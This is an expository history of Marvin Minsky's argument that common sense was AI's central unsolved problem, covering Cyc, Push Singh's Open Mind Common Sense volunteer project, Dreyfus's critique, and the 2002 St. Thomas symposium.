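# Marvin Minsky's commonsense reasoning agenda and the Open Mind Common Sense project

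## Minsky's case that common sense was AI's main unsolved problem, 1968 to 2003

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about objects, people and daily life but rarely states, such as that you can pull something with a string but not push it. Commonsense reasoning means using that knowledge to explain, predict, plan and understand in ordinary situations. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) and of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued for decades that computers lacked both and that this was their main shortcoming. He thought programs could match specialists at specialist tasks but would stay narrow until they had a child's everyday knowledge and many ways of using it. Two large projects aimed to supply that knowledge. In Douglas Lenat's Cyc, begun in 1984, people wrote it by hand in a formal logical language.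 Open Mind Common Sense, which Minsky's student Push Singh started at the MIT Media Lab, collected it in plain English from volunteers on the web from 2000 onwards.

### Chips, string and a silent piggy bank

Minsky's *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (2000) states the case compactly. Minsky declined to begin by defining common sense, arguing that definitions can do harm "when you don't yet know what you're talking about", and worked from examples instead. The first, borrowed from Lenat, is the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." A reader infers far more than the words state. "He" refers to Fred, who is a customer in a restaurant, a few feet from the waiter. He wants potato chips, not wood chips, and any portion will do. He expects the food within minutes and will start eating soon after it comes. The two speak the same language, and the waiter is old enough to hold a job.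 Fred also assumes that the waiter infers all of this, which is why such a short sentence is enough.

The second example is the word "string". Any child knows that string can tie up a package, that it is not good to eat, that a box must be open before the string can go in, and that someone whose string you steal will be annoyed. The last two facts connect what the child knows about string to what the child knows about containers and property. Minsky pictured all this knowledge as a semantic network, a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are labelled relations.

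The piggy bank comes from Eugene Charniak's 1974 MIT thesis on children's stories. Jack needs money, shakes his piggy bank and is disappointed when it makes no sound. The story never mentions coins, so to understand his disappointment a reader has to know that piggy banks hold coins, that coins rattle, and what a person short of money hopes for. Minsky thought a reader might simulate the feel and sound of a shaken bank or, more likely, reason by analogy from a similar event in memory. He doubted that formal logic could handle such reasoning well, because it would require breaking knowledge of human goals and reactions into many small, separate axioms.

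### Why expert programs stayed narrow

AI programs could do adult tasks before they could do children's. As Minsky pointed out in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), James Slagle's 1961 program solved calculus problems well enough to earn an A on an MIT exam, while programs that could stack and rearrange children's blocks arrived only around 1970. Slagle's program held about 100 facts. Terry Winograd's blocks program needed about a thousand, on shape, colour, space, time, words and syntax, as well as more ways for its parts to interrupt and correct one another. If one part provisionally read "pick" as a verb in "Pick up the block", another could check whether a block was something that can be picked up. The two programs had different aims, so the comparison is only an illustration, but most people would have guessed the opposite result. Minsky concluded from it that expert thinking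 is often simpler than play, since an expert can get by on deep, narrow knowledge, while a child building a toy house has to combine knowledge of balance, support, colour and space with some skill at managing the job.

Expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to one specialist field, exploited this. As Minsky put it in 2000, they worked inside small, tidy worlds. He blamed the way programmers had learned to work, which was to find the best representation of the problem, the best representation of the knowledge, and the best procedure. A representation is the form in which a program stores knowledge, such as logical formulas, stories, networks of concepts or numerical weights. Each step is sensible, but the result is a program that does one job and has no alternative when its one method fails.

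In 1982 Minsky used the number three to illustrate how people switch to another way of understanding something when one fails. A child can recognise three things by counting them, by matching them against a standard set, or by seeing a pair and one more. None of these is the real meaning of three, and a child who gets stuck with one tries another, often without noticing the change. Mathematicians prefer a single chain of definitions because it fails as soon as any step is wrong, which exposes the error. Minsky argued that this is useful in mathematics but makes such a chain a bad model of a mind.

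To switch between methods, a machine needs to know about the methods themselves. Minsky called knowing how each one tends to fail "negative expertise," and he wanted machines to use how something had gone wrong as a clue to what to do next. For instance, if achieving the first goal spoiled the second, the machine should reverse their order. Most programs of the time backed up to an earlier decision and tried something else.

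So a machine with common sense would need a great deal of knowledge, several ways to represent it, and knowledge of when each method fails. This idea began before Minsky's essays of the 1980s. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert distinguished a "power" strategy, which looks for faster computers or better general search, from a "knowledge" strategy, which looks for better ways to express and use particular knowledge. They favoured the second and pointed to programs that proved theorems from a list of axioms. These programs did acceptably on small problems but slowed down exponentially as the body of knowledge grew. Minsky and Papert also remarked that the commonsense knowledge needed just to get to the airport or change a tire would fill a small book.

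John McCarthy agreed with Minsky that AI programs lacked common sense but, unlike him, looked to logic for the remedy. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), McCarthy wrote that expert systems were useful but that hardly any had much common sense, and that many applications would require it.

### The causal-diversity matrix

A machine with several representations needs a way to choose among them, and Minsky admitted that little was known about how to do this. He had proposed, in a sketch in *Future of AI Technology* (1992), asking how many causes bear on a problem and how large an effect each has. When a person lies on a soft bed, millions of tiny fibres push up against the skin, and nobody would notice if one disappeared. The bed also rests on four legs, and losing one of those would matter a good deal. Putting the number of causes on one axis and the size of each effect on the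 other gives what Minsky called the causal-diversity matrix.

Where there are few causes with small effects, the problem is easy. A program can search every possibility or look up the answer.

The fibres belong in the corner for many causes with small effects. Statistical methods and neural networks do well here because they combine many pieces of weak evidence, as when a program uses thousands of pixels to decide whether a patch of an image shows skin or cloud. Minsky expected them to fail when the causes differ in kind and interact in ways that are hard to predict. He added that feed-forward networks, in which signals run only from input to output, usually lack the short-term memory needed for problems with many steps.

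The four legs are a case of few causes with large effects, which suits symbolic and logical reasoning. The weakness of this kind of reasoning is again long problems, where the number of possibilities to search can grow exponentially.

Problems with many causes that have large effects are usually unsolvable by any method, unless the system is linear, meaning that the effects add up. Such a problem has to be redescribed using fewer, more relevant features, which is hard for a program with only one kind of description. Problems with several causes of modest effect fall between the corners. Minsky placed classical AI, which uses rules of thumb to limit a search, in this middle region. He also placed reasoning from plans, analogies and past cases there, but closer to the intractable corner, and he thought most real-world problems needed methods of this second kind.

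The matrix is a sketch, and it is circular, because the number of causes a problem has depends on the description one starts with. The bed's four legs, for example, are also many millions of wood fibres. The matrix can therefore help a machine choose among several descriptions it already has, but it can't help produce the first one. Minsky offered no procedure for counting causes and no experiments, and he expected better methods to replace the matrix eventually. It does show why he thought the quarrels in his field were futile. He wrote that advocates of logic, neural networks and semantic networks each had a sound complaint about the others, and that the answer was to combine all three approaches in one system.

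### How much a person knows

Minsky tried several times to estimate how much knowledge common sense requires. His first attempt is in his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a collection of early AI work. He listed the categories of things an ordinary person knows, including the uses of a few thousand objects and assorted facts about people and organisations, and found fewer than ten areas with more than ten thousand "links" each. From this he estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. He thought a million, well organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence, and suggested that unconvinced readers multiply his figures by ten.

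By 2000 Minsky's estimate had grown to millions of units for language alone, since perhaps a thousand common words each have links to thousands of other concepts. He supposed that vision, hearing, touch, handling things and social life each needed a structure of similar size. In section 6.2 of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, he allowed about a million items for each important realm of knowledge. It is easy to think of a dozen such realms and hard to think of a hundred, so he put the total at a few dozen million, several hundred times the 1968 figure for ordinary competence. He based all these estimates, including the one from 1968, on introspection.

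Minsky also used memory experiments as a separate check. According to the 2000 article, nobody had repeatably shown that a person can later reproduce more than about one bit for every two seconds of prolonged study. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so even someone who studied nonstop would retain at most some 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes, a year. The book uses a higher rate of 2 bits a second, which the psychologist Thomas Landauer had reported in 1986. This gives 8 megabytes a year and no more than 4 billion bits over a lifetime, which would fit on a compact disc. Spread over thirty million items, that is about 130 bits each, or roughly sixteen typed characters, so the two estimates are at least compatible. But the experiments tested only what people could reproduce afterwards. Minsky himself objected that visual and manual skills may take up much more memory, but he could not settle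 the question because nobody had a good way to measure them.

The obstacle, then, was collecting the knowledge rather than storing it. An imaginary entrepreneur in the 2000 article suggests a system that searches the whole web, with millions of helpers, for everything it needs. Minsky replied that people have never recorded much of their commonsense knowledge because it seemed too obvious to write down. He added that a machine cannot learn something before it has a suitable way to represent it, and that without some initial common sense it cannot tell which changes to itself are improvements. He raised similar objections to the "baby machine", a system meant to reach broad competence by learning from very little built-in structure. He wrote that several such projects had made progress and then stalled, and he suspected that they had failed to develop new representations. The unwritten knowledge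 looked like the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since people can write down obvious things when asked.

### Dreyfus: skill instead of facts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that common sense was a store of facts that a machine could be given. According to Brey (2001), when Dreyfus was an assistant professor at MIT in the early 1960s, students told him that the work of Minsky's laboratory had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His reply grew into a 1972 book, whose last edition is *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Dreyfus criticised Minsky's 1968 estimate of how many facts a machine would need because Minsky had not first asked whether everyday understanding consists of facts. To recognise a chair, Dreyfus argued, is to understand how it relates to human bodies, to the institution of furniture and to the certainty of getting tired, and none of these can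 be broken down into separate elements any more than the chair can.

Even a program that had the commonsense facts would still have to find the ones that matter at a given moment. In an example from a university handout, *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98*, a jockey's past record is relevant to the next race, but the plants beside the track are not, unless the jockey is allergic to goldenrod. Rules of relevance would need further rules to say when they apply. Minsky used frames, stored outlines of typical situations, for such cases. Dreyfus foresaw "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts", as quoted in the Physics World article *Why Artificial Intelligence Has Brought Scientists and Philosophers Together*.

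An exchange about translation shows where Minsky and Dreyfus disagreed. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued that no program could tell that "pen" means a playpen in a story where a child's toy box turns up in the pen. Readers can tell because they know the relative sizes of these things, but he thought the number of facts people know was "in a certain very pregnant sense, infinite". Minsky proposed building some commonsense geometry and physics into the program. Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel had picked a bad example because it invited this reply, and preferred the sentence "He follows Marx". In a conversation about the history of ideas, nobody takes it to mean trailing Groucho down the street, and Dreyfus held that people rule this out through a sense of the situation rather than physics. Minsky would have counted the situation as more knowledge. His 2000 article reproduces Lenat's list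 of what speakers share, which includes the preceding sentences, their surroundings, their roles and their memories of each other, but Dreyfus thought such a list was endless.

Dreyfus's argument rested on the claim that common sense is mostly know-how in dealing with things and people. He took his account of how people acquire this skill from his brother Stuart. On this account, a beginner at chess follows rules about features of the board. With long experience, players gradually stop using the features and rules, until as grandmasters they simply see the right move. Dreyfus compared insisting that they must still be following the rules unconsciously to insisting that a cyclist who once needed training wheels now rides on invisible ones.

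Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Minsky, who never thought a list of facts would be enough. In 1971 he and Papert already wanted to represent knowledge as procedures, and they refused to draw a sharp line between knowing how to solve a problem and having a procedure that solves it. They applied this to physical skills too, reporting that a child takes perhaps fifteen minutes to learn to walk on stilts, but only five if someone says to keep pulling them up. They concluded that practice works largely through distinct changes to an inner program, so the appearance of slow improvement is mostly an illusion. *The Emotion Machine* adds the example of a professor who complained after a lecture that he could no longer remember which concepts were hard. On this view, experts turn high-level skills into low-level scripts that leave few traces in memory, so their failure to report any rules proves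 little about what goes on in their minds.

That refutes the charge that Minsky saw only facts, but it leaves the harder question of whether a skill can be written as a program at all. Each side argued this from what it found plausible, and the stilts example is an anecdote. Dreyfus reported the criticism that he had described only how expertise feels, and he admitted that the first mechanism he suggested, holograms stored in the brain, had convinced nobody. From the mid-1980s he pointed to neural networks, which learn from examples to connect situations with responses and contain no explicit rules. Minsky expected such systems to do useful things but "never develop much cleverness", because they hold all their knowledge as numbers and have no higher level at which to represent what the numbers mean. He gave a thin answer on relevance, saying that retrieval must rest largely on analogy without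 explaining how a machine would find the right analogy.

### "Brain-dead since the 1970s"

By the turn of the century, Minsky was angry that so few people were working on common sense. In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense* (2002), he contrasted perhaps a hundred thousand people writing specialised programs with about a dozen in the world working on what almost every child can do. He blamed "physics envy", by which he meant the wish to reduce the mind to a few simple formulas. In an interview reprinted in Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, he complained that researchers were carving out ever smaller specialities.

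In May 2003, Wired reported a speech in which Minsky declared that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s". He especially criticized the building of autonomous robots, according to Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005). The post also mentions a common complaint among AI researchers, that people treat a task such as chess as proof of intelligence only until a computer can do it. That complaint does not apply to Minsky, who had said since 1971 that success at specialist tasks would not add up to general ability. A stronger objection to his position is that he would not define common sense, so his colleagues had no test that could have shown him wrong.

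The AI researcher Jim Davies, who called Minsky his hero, felt criticized along with everyone else but partly agreed. In *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped* (2005), he wrote that he was increasingly dissatisfied with a field that seemed to avoid the hard problems, and he named Cyc as the one great project then under way on common sense. Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) reported that the researchers Minsky criticized said they were a bit insulted, though nobody seemed much surprised. It suggested that if Minsky was unhappy with what others were doing, he should work on the problem himself. By then Singh's website had been collecting sentences from volunteers for more than two years.

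## How Open Mind Common Sense collected knowledge from volunteers, 1999 to 2002

According to *Like Minds* (Kushner, 2008), Push Singh read Minsky's *The Society of Mind* as a high-school student near Montreal and went to MIT in 1991 to study with him. *Why AI Failed* (Singh, 1996) gave five reasons for the field's slow progress over the previous decade. The field had broken up into subfields with separate technical languages. Researchers looked for simple explanations of complex things, a habit that Singh, and later Minsky, called physics envy. Many had lost sight of human-level intelligence, partly because large, risky projects were hard to fund. Others spent their time building robots when they could have been testing algorithms. Finally, researchers had tried to get around the need for commonsense knowledge. Singh admitted that building a system with such knowledge more or less meant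 solving AI, but he thought researchers had no choice. Bill Gates wrote back that the observations were correct and asked to see future papers.

The essay did not say who would supply the knowledge. By the end of the decade, Singh thought the public might. David Stork, chief scientist at Ricoh's Silicon Valley laboratory, was starting the Open Mind Initiative, a plan for volunteers to teach computers over the web. Discover's *Common Sense on a Chip* quotes Stork's estimate that Americans alone had wasted 10 trillion mouse clicks on computer solitaire. He planned sites where people would teach a computer to recognise speech and handwriting, and Singh's site became the initiative's common sense project. Singh wanted a system that could reason as well as a seven-year-old, and expected a smarter search engine long before that.

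Work on the project started at the Media Lab in 1999. In *Open Mind Common Sense*, Catherine Havasi, one of nine undergraduates whom Singh credited with building the site, recalls the method as "harnessing the power of bored people on the internet". The site opened in September 2000, and Singh announced it in an online discussion group about books.

In *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* (2002), an essay for the website KurzweilAI.net, Singh explained that every ordinary person has the common sense that machines lack. Volunteers could therefore supply it, whereas programmers building a medical expert system have to find doctors and question them at length. Singh's model was the Open Directory Project, in which tens of thousands of volunteers had sorted several million websites into categories. More than a hundred million people were online, and he wrote that "the problem could be solved"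 if each of them contributed one piece of knowledge.

### Minsky's objections to collecting knowledge on the web

In August 2000, a month before Open Mind Common Sense launched, Minsky published his reply to an imaginary entrepreneur with millions of web helpers. He objected that people had never written down much of their commonsense knowledge, that suitable representations must come first, and that a machine needs some judgment before it can improve itself. He added that a machine that learned by itself would also need to know a good deal about psychology, including its own, to make sense of what it heard and saw.

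Singh's project looks much like the entrepreneur's proposal, and Havasi names Minsky among the people she worked with on it. But it addressed only the objection about unrecorded knowledge. Hardly anyone would write down what a hammer is for, but people will say so when asked on a web page. The site avoided the need for judgment, because people chose what to enter and the machine did not have to learn anything, and it postponed the problem of representation.

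Singh accepted both remaining objections. In his essay, he repeated John McCarthy's remark that a program can learn something only if it is capable of being told it. He thought researchers would have to build a commonsense system by hand before they could build one that learned common sense by itself. He hoped the website would spread that work among thousands of people.

### Stories, blanks and photographs

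By early 2002 the site had about 25 activities, each designed to collect one kind of knowledge. Volunteers could list objects that tend to appear together, give the likely effects of an action, explain how two words are related, or describe a short animation, such as one of a small red ball rolling past a big blue one. In *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, Singh (2002) explained this variety in Minsky's terms, saying that common sense needs many kinds of representation and that the hard part is getting them to work together.

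One activity showed volunteers a two-sentence story in which Bob had a cold and went to the doctor. They typed in the knowledge they thought a reader would need. Some filled in what came before and after, writing that Bob was feeling sick and that the doctor made him feel better. Others described the characters, writing, for example, that the doctor wore a stethoscope round his neck and might have worn a white coat. Others gave general rules, such as that a sneezing person is probably sick. Minsky's article had included a similar list of unstated knowledge about Fred and his chips, but an expert had written it.

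Other activities gave volunteers templates, which were sentences with blanks to fill in, such as "A hammer is for ____". Similar templates covered what people want, the effects of eating a sandwich and where to look for a bed.

A program can process a filled template easily, because the designer already knows how the missing phrase relates to the rest. But templates collect only the kinds of knowledge their designers have thought of. Singh wanted to learn from the volunteers what sorts of common sense people could express, so he kept free text as well.

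The site also collected longer pieces. Volunteers described photographs in plain English, and one wrote that a mother was holding her baby, that they were looking into each other's eyes, and that both were happy. Volunteers also wrote very short stories to fit a title or illustrate a fact. In a story about flashlights, the narrator cannot see in the dark, fetches a flashlight, turns it on and sees much better. Singh wanted such stories so that programs could reason by analogy. A program that needed to see in the dark could look up the flashlight story and do what the narrator did.

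Singh sorted about 400,000 items that about 8,000 people had contributed to the site into some 90 groups by sentence pattern. Scripts and plans made up 14.4% of the items, causes and functions 11.9%, locations about 10%, photo descriptions 5.4%, and story events only 1.8%. About a third of the items fitted none of the patterns. Most volunteers supplied single facts, which are quick to type.

### Why the entries were in English

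Singh chose English over CycL, the formal language of Lenat's Cyc project, because ordinary web users would not learn a complex language and its huge vocabulary of terms. He also thought that everyday knowledge covers so many subjects that any invented language able to express it all would have to be at least as complex as English. Parsing software had also improved. Singh cited programs that labelled parts of speech with over 99% accuracy and others that recovered the grammar of newspaper sentences with about 90% accuracy.

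Singh answered the usual complaint that English is ambiguous by arguing that ambiguity comes from people, who do not agree on where ideas begin and end. One person's idea of a vacation differs from another's, and writing the word in a formal language does not remove the difference. This is a fair point about vague concepts, but it does not address words with several distinct meanings. A parser can identify "pen" as a noun without determining whether the volunteer meant a writing tool or a playpen. A formal language requires people to choose a meaning when they enter a fact. Because the project accepted English, it left that choice to whatever program would later use the data. Speer (2007), in *Learning Common Sense Knowledge from User Interaction and Principal Component Analysis*, a thesis from the same project, noted that turning the sentences into a form useful to a computer would take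 some effort.

### From a sick cat to a veterinarian

Singh's first approach was to skip the translation and reason directly in English. His program REFORMULATOR stored sentences after a light grammatical analysis. It matched them against rules to produce new sentences, which could trigger more rules.

Some rules drew conclusions, such as "cats are animals" from "cats are mammals" and "mammals are animals". Others replaced an ambiguous phrase with a clearer one, split a long sentence into short ones, or merged short ones. Paraphrase rules connected different ways of saying roughly the same thing, such as "Bob likes to eat apples" and "Eating an apple will make Bob happy". The program needed paraphrase rules because two volunteers seldom word an idea the same way, and a rule written for one wording will miss the other.

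Singh demonstrated the program on web search. People new to search engines, he had noticed, often type in their problem when they should be typing in what would solve it. Someone whose pet is ill might enter "My cat is sick". REFORMULATOR would reason from this until it reached something the user wants to do that is also a concrete action, and then search for that. The chain runs as follows:

1. People care about their pets, and I am a person, so I care about my pets.
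2. My cat is sick, and a cat is a kind of pet, so my pet is sick.
3. A veterinarian helps sick pets, so a veterinarian heals sick pets, and therefore makes sick pets healthy.
4. A veterinarian is a kind of person, so calling a veterinarian is a concrete action.
5. I care about my pets, so I want my pets to be healthy.
6. I want my pets to be healthy, my pet is sick, and a veterinarian makes sick pets healthy, so I want to call a veterinarian.
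7. I want to call a veterinarian, and calling one is a concrete action, so the program searches for "call a veterinarian".

Anyone can follow each step, so mistakes are easy to trace, which Singh considered an advantage. But the demonstration shows little about how the method would work on other queries. Singh gave the program seven facts, including the query itself, and eight rules, all chosen to lead to the veterinarian. Many of the rules fail for other subjects. The rule that turns "helps" into "heals" works for veterinarians, but it would also imply that a waiter who helps customers heals them. The rule behind step 5, that if I care about something I want it to be healthy, makes sense for a cat but not for punctuality.

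The published chain also has a gap. Singh supplied the fact that a veterinarian helps sick animals, but step 3 starts from sick pets. The seven facts don't include the fact that pets are animals. Even if they did, the program's rule about kinds of things only moves from the specific to the general, as from a cat to a pet, so it couldn't turn a statement about animals into one about pets. Human readers supply the missing step without noticing, which is why commonsense knowledge usually goes unrecorded.

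Singh called the program a first attempt and did not expect its conclusions always to be right. He argued that a large commonsense system could never be free of errors, so it should reach a conclusion by several independent arguments, just as a table with many weak legs can stand even if some are broken. He also looked for uses in which a wrong guess would do little harm. Henry Lieberman and his students at the Media Lab were developing Aria, which suggested photographs to go with an e-mail as the user typed. The user could ignore any wrong suggestions. If the user mentioned meeting Mary's sister Judy, Aria might offer a picture labelled "Mary and her bridesmaids", because a bridesmaid is often the bride's sister.

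### How good the data was

Singh had a rival from the start in Chris McKinstry, a Canadian telescope operator in Chile who had launched Mindpixel in July 2000. The site collected statements that people could mark true or false. McKinstry offered contributors shares in his company and required them to check one another's entries. When Singh announced his own site, McKinstry objected that it had no such check and asked how Singh would "keep garbage out" without one.

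Singh, Lin and colleagues published the project's own evaluation in *Open Mind Common Sense: Knowledge Acquisition from the General Public* (2002). By August 2002 the site had collected 456,195 items from 9,296 people. The evaluators gave seven judges a sample of 3,245 items. The judges assessed 3,009 and marked 12.3% of those as garbage. The mean rating for truth was 4.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the sample was representative, the database contained about 56,000 garbage entries, but most of the rest was sound.

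Speer's 2007 study supports this finding. People rated 80.8% of a sample of the project's existing statements as generally or occasionally true. This is a loose standard, since a statement that is only occasionally true can mislead a program that treats it as a rule.

This was a good result for a site that let anyone contribute and offered no reward for sensible answers. Ethan Zuckerman, who talked to Singh in June 2005, reported that Singh was pleasantly surprised by how little bogus material came in. Zuckerman suspected that vandals lost interest because, unlike on Wikipedia, they could hardly see their graffiti after submitting it. If so, the feature that discouraged vandals also made it hard for honest volunteers to see what happened to their contributions.

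The judges rated the quality of individual sentences. They did not measure coverage, meaning how much of what a person knows about a subject the database contained, or whether a program could reason with the sentences. A test of coverage might have checked whether the database held the facts needed to understand a children's story, such as the one about Jack and his silent piggy bank. A database with thousands of true sentences about cats and none about money could score 5 out of 5 for truth and still fail on coverage and reasoning. Zuckerman was impressed by the method of collection but less clear about what the knowledge could eventually be used for.

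### Four centuries to go

In his essay, Singh estimated that a person has hundreds of millions of pieces of commonsense knowledge. He based this on several earlier estimates. Some researchers had started from the rate at which people form long-term memories, some had multiplied the number of words a person knows by the amount known about each, and others had counted neurons and guessed how much each could store. Several of these estimates gave similar totals, which reassured Singh. But Minsky worked from similar evidence and arrived at only a few dozen million, which makes the agreement less convincing.

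In its first two years the site collected about 20,000 items a month. At that rate it would have needed more than four centuries to reach 100 million items, the low end of Singh's range, and about 125 years to reach 30 million, a figure in line with Minsky's estimate. Repeated items would make these times longer, and volunteers who cannot see one another's entries are likely to repeat the most obvious facts.

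Singh had hoped that growth in the number of volunteers would solve this. The average contributor had entered about 49 items, so reaching 100 million would have required some two million people, over two hundred times as many as had taken part. Instead, growth slowed. KDnuggets' *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* (2005), a summary of an article by Lieberman, Liu and Singh, gives about 600,000 items from more than 14,000 people. Zuckerman reports more than 750,000 items from roughly 16,000 people by June 2005, or fewer than 9,000 new items a month since August 2002. According to Havasi, the English collection eventually passed a million sentences, about 1% of 100 million.

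Still, Singh pointed out in 2002 that the site already held about a quarter as many items as Cyc, after a fraction of the time and at a tiny fraction of the cost. The comparison overstates what the site had achieved, because an English sentence that no program has interpreted is less useful to a computer than a formal assertion.

### The second version

The paper that reported the evaluation also described a second version of the site, which was meant to fix the weaknesses of the first. It relied much more on templates, which volunteers could now construct as well as fill in. This made entries easier to process but risked the narrowness that Singh had worried about. The new version also tagged words with their senses, so that a later program would not have to infer which kind of pen a sentence was about. It also let volunteers review one another's entries, the check McKinstry had said was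 missing.

The most ambitious change was to give volunteers feedback through analogies. In one example, a volunteer enters "a mother can have a baby", and the system responds with an analogy to knowledge it already has. This gives people some sign that the machine is using what they typed, and a bad analogy can prompt them to add the fact that rules it out. Singh hoped that applications would eventually collect knowledge in the same way. Someone who saw a search engine or photo program make a strange inference would have a reason to correct it.

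As Speer recounts, Tim Chklovski, another researcher at MIT, complained in 2003 that the original site did not use the knowledge it had gathered to guide what it collected next. His own system, Learner, used Open Mind's data to do this. It took an object and found others with the most similar sets of known properties. If many of these shared a property that was not recorded for the first object, Learner inferred that the object might have it too. For example, if the data showed that newspapers and magazines were much like books, and that people read both, the system could generate the question of whether people read books, which a volunteer would only have to answer with yes or no.

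These changes could make each entry cleaner and direct volunteers towards gaps. But tagging and reviewing also take time, so the changes did little to bring the collection closer to hundreds of millions of entries, and the system still had no general way to reason with the entries it had. McKinstry thought the answer was to train a neural network on the collected statements, an idea Singh had called "clearly ridiculous" in 2000. In July 2002 McKinstry tried again and sent Singh a paper on language models, which are programs that learn the statistics of text. Singh replied that current statistical methods were too weak to learn complex things. He wrote that large datasets such as theirs helped, "but we're still missing the right learning component".

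## Cyc, Open Mind and the plan for a reasoning architecture, 2002 to 2006

By 2002 Open Mind Common Sense had hundreds of thousands of English sentences but no general way to reason with them. Douglas Lenat's Cyc could reason with everything in its knowledge base, the store of statements it searches, because people had written each statement, or assertion, in logic, but this took years of skilled work. Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium and had run it through his own company, Cycorp, since 1995. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) estimated that the project had taken a person-century of effort so far and had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms. The program had inferred millions more.

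### How Cyc works

Cyc's staff, known as Cyclists, included programmers and philosophers. They wrote in CycL, whose fixed vocabulary gives each concept one name, whether the concept is France, the collection of all trees or the relation between siblings. Functions make new terms from old ones. For example, the fruit function takes a kind of plant and gives the collection of its fruits. The staff used these parts to build general rules. Under one rule, every chordate, a group that includes all vertebrates, has a female animal as its mother. If Cyc has the assertion that cats are chordates, it can conclude that a particular cat has a mother even though nobody has entered anything about that cat.

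Contradictions are a danger to a logic-based system like Cyc, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Yet people accept both that vampires do not exist and that Dracula is a vampire. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into microtheories, each a set of assertions that hold in one context, such as the everyday world or a particular novel. Each microtheory must be internally consistent, though it may contradict others.

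Cyc's inference engine answered questions by searching for proofs. Specialised modules helped it, each with its own algorithm for a certain kind of problem, such as working out the order of events. So Cyc combined several methods of inference, though nearly all of them worked on knowledge in the same form.

Singh showed how the two projects would store the same fact. A notation like Cyc's would represent it as ($kissevent $John $Mary), while his own program, REFORMULATOR, kept the sentence "John kissed Mary". Whoever enters the formula has to decide which John it is about and specify that the kiss is between people, not billiard balls. Any rule about kissing then applies directly. Anyone can type the English sentence, but another volunteer may write "Mary got a kiss from John", and the program then needs a paraphrase rule.

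Singh considered asking volunteers to write in a canonical English with one permitted way to express each idea, so that they could enter "A cat is a mammal" but not "Cats are mammals". He decided that people would be nearly as unwilling to learn this as to learn logic. He also considered translating volunteers' sentences into Cyc's vocabulary afterwards, a task that had daunted even Cyc's developers. He tried using statistics to interpret ambiguous words. For "president", his program compared the surrounding words with those on web pages about the president of the United States ("America", "Bush", "election") and about company presidents ("stock", "CEO", "investors"). Singh described the method as far from perfect.

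| | Cyc | Open Mind Common Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters knowledge | Trained staff | Volunteers on the web |
| Language | CycL | Plain English, as free text or in templates |
| Ambiguity | Staff choose a defined concept when they enter a fact | A later program must interpret the words; the second version added word-sense tags |
| Errors | Staff debug the entries; a microtheory may not contradict itself | No review by other volunteers until the second version |
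| Size around 2002 | Over 1 million facts and rules | About 456,000 items |
| Cost by 2002 | $60 million and 600 person-years | A tiny fraction of Cyc's |
| Access | Proprietary, with a small free version from 2002 | Free to download |

In his doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE*, Singh (2005) blamed much of the difficulty of collecting knowledge on the wish to remove all ambiguity. He repeated a story from the AI researcher Pat Hayes about a group of people who were defining concepts for a knowledge base. They argued over whether a painting on the wall was "in" the room, and then more fiercely over whether the paint on the wall was. Singh thought that such distinctions have no natural end unless some purpose guides them. But he also acknowledged that many of his volunteers' sentences lacked context, were too general, or used one word in several senses, which caused trouble when a program tried to reason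 with them.

In a 1998 interview Minsky called Cyc the best system based on common sense and Lenat "a brilliant guy". But he objected that Lenat had made Cyc the secret property of a company. He thought Lenat should be handing out copies so that other people could understand how it worked and add their own ideas. In spring 2002 Cycorp released a free version, OpenCyc, but it held only 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts.

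### The St. Thomas symposium

Minsky, Singh and Lenat met in April 2002 at a symposium on St. Thomas, in the U.S. Virgin Islands. Jeffrey Epstein funded the symposium, and twenty people took part. They wanted to design a machine with common sense, and one question was whether Cyc could supply the machine's knowledge.

Lenat estimated that a system with an adult's common sense might need 100 million units of knowledge, up to a hundred times what Cyc had. Cyc's assertions had cost about $30 to $60 each, so the full set would have cost $3 billion to $6 billion. Cycorp was therefore building interfaces for people with no training in logic, and Lenat hoped that thousands of volunteers would eventually teach Cyc, much as volunteers already contributed to Open Mind. Over the same period, Open Mind was moving towards Cyc's way of checking contributions by adding word-sense tags and reviews.

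Many attendees thought Cyc would be useful, and some wanted to build on it. Others were sharply critical. Jeffrey Siskind, who worked on computer vision, doubted that it had the spatial and perceptual knowledge a program needs to interpret a scene. Roger Schank, who had long studied how people understand stories, argued that axioms were the wrong material for generalisation and analogy, and that a library of cases and narratives would work better. Srini Narayanan worried that Cyc was not based closely enough on what cognitive scientists had learned about how people make commonsense inferences. Oliver Steele pointed out that the group could not agree whether Cyc was 90% of the solution or 10%, and that only building something would settle the question.

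Minsky's own reservation was that a fact gives a machine no guidance about when to use it. He predicted that each item in Cyc might need four kinds of advice attached to it:

- the problems it could help to solve
- the ways of thinking it could take part in
- the known arguments for and against using it
- how to adapt it to new contexts

For example, the advice attached to the fact that a string can pull but not push might be that the fact is useful when something is out of reach, belongs to reasoning about physical objects, doesn't help if the string is too weak for the load, and also applies to ropes and chains. This advice is sensible, but somebody would have to supply it, and doing so for 100 million items would take several times as much work as entering the facts.

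### Adult machines and baby machines

Minsky regarded Cyc as an "adult machine" that starts with a great deal of knowledge about the world. The fashionable alternative was the baby machine, which starts with almost nothing and learns. His examples of baby machines were genetic programming, robots that learned to associate what they sensed with how they moved, and chatbots that tried to learn language by generalising from thousands of conversations.

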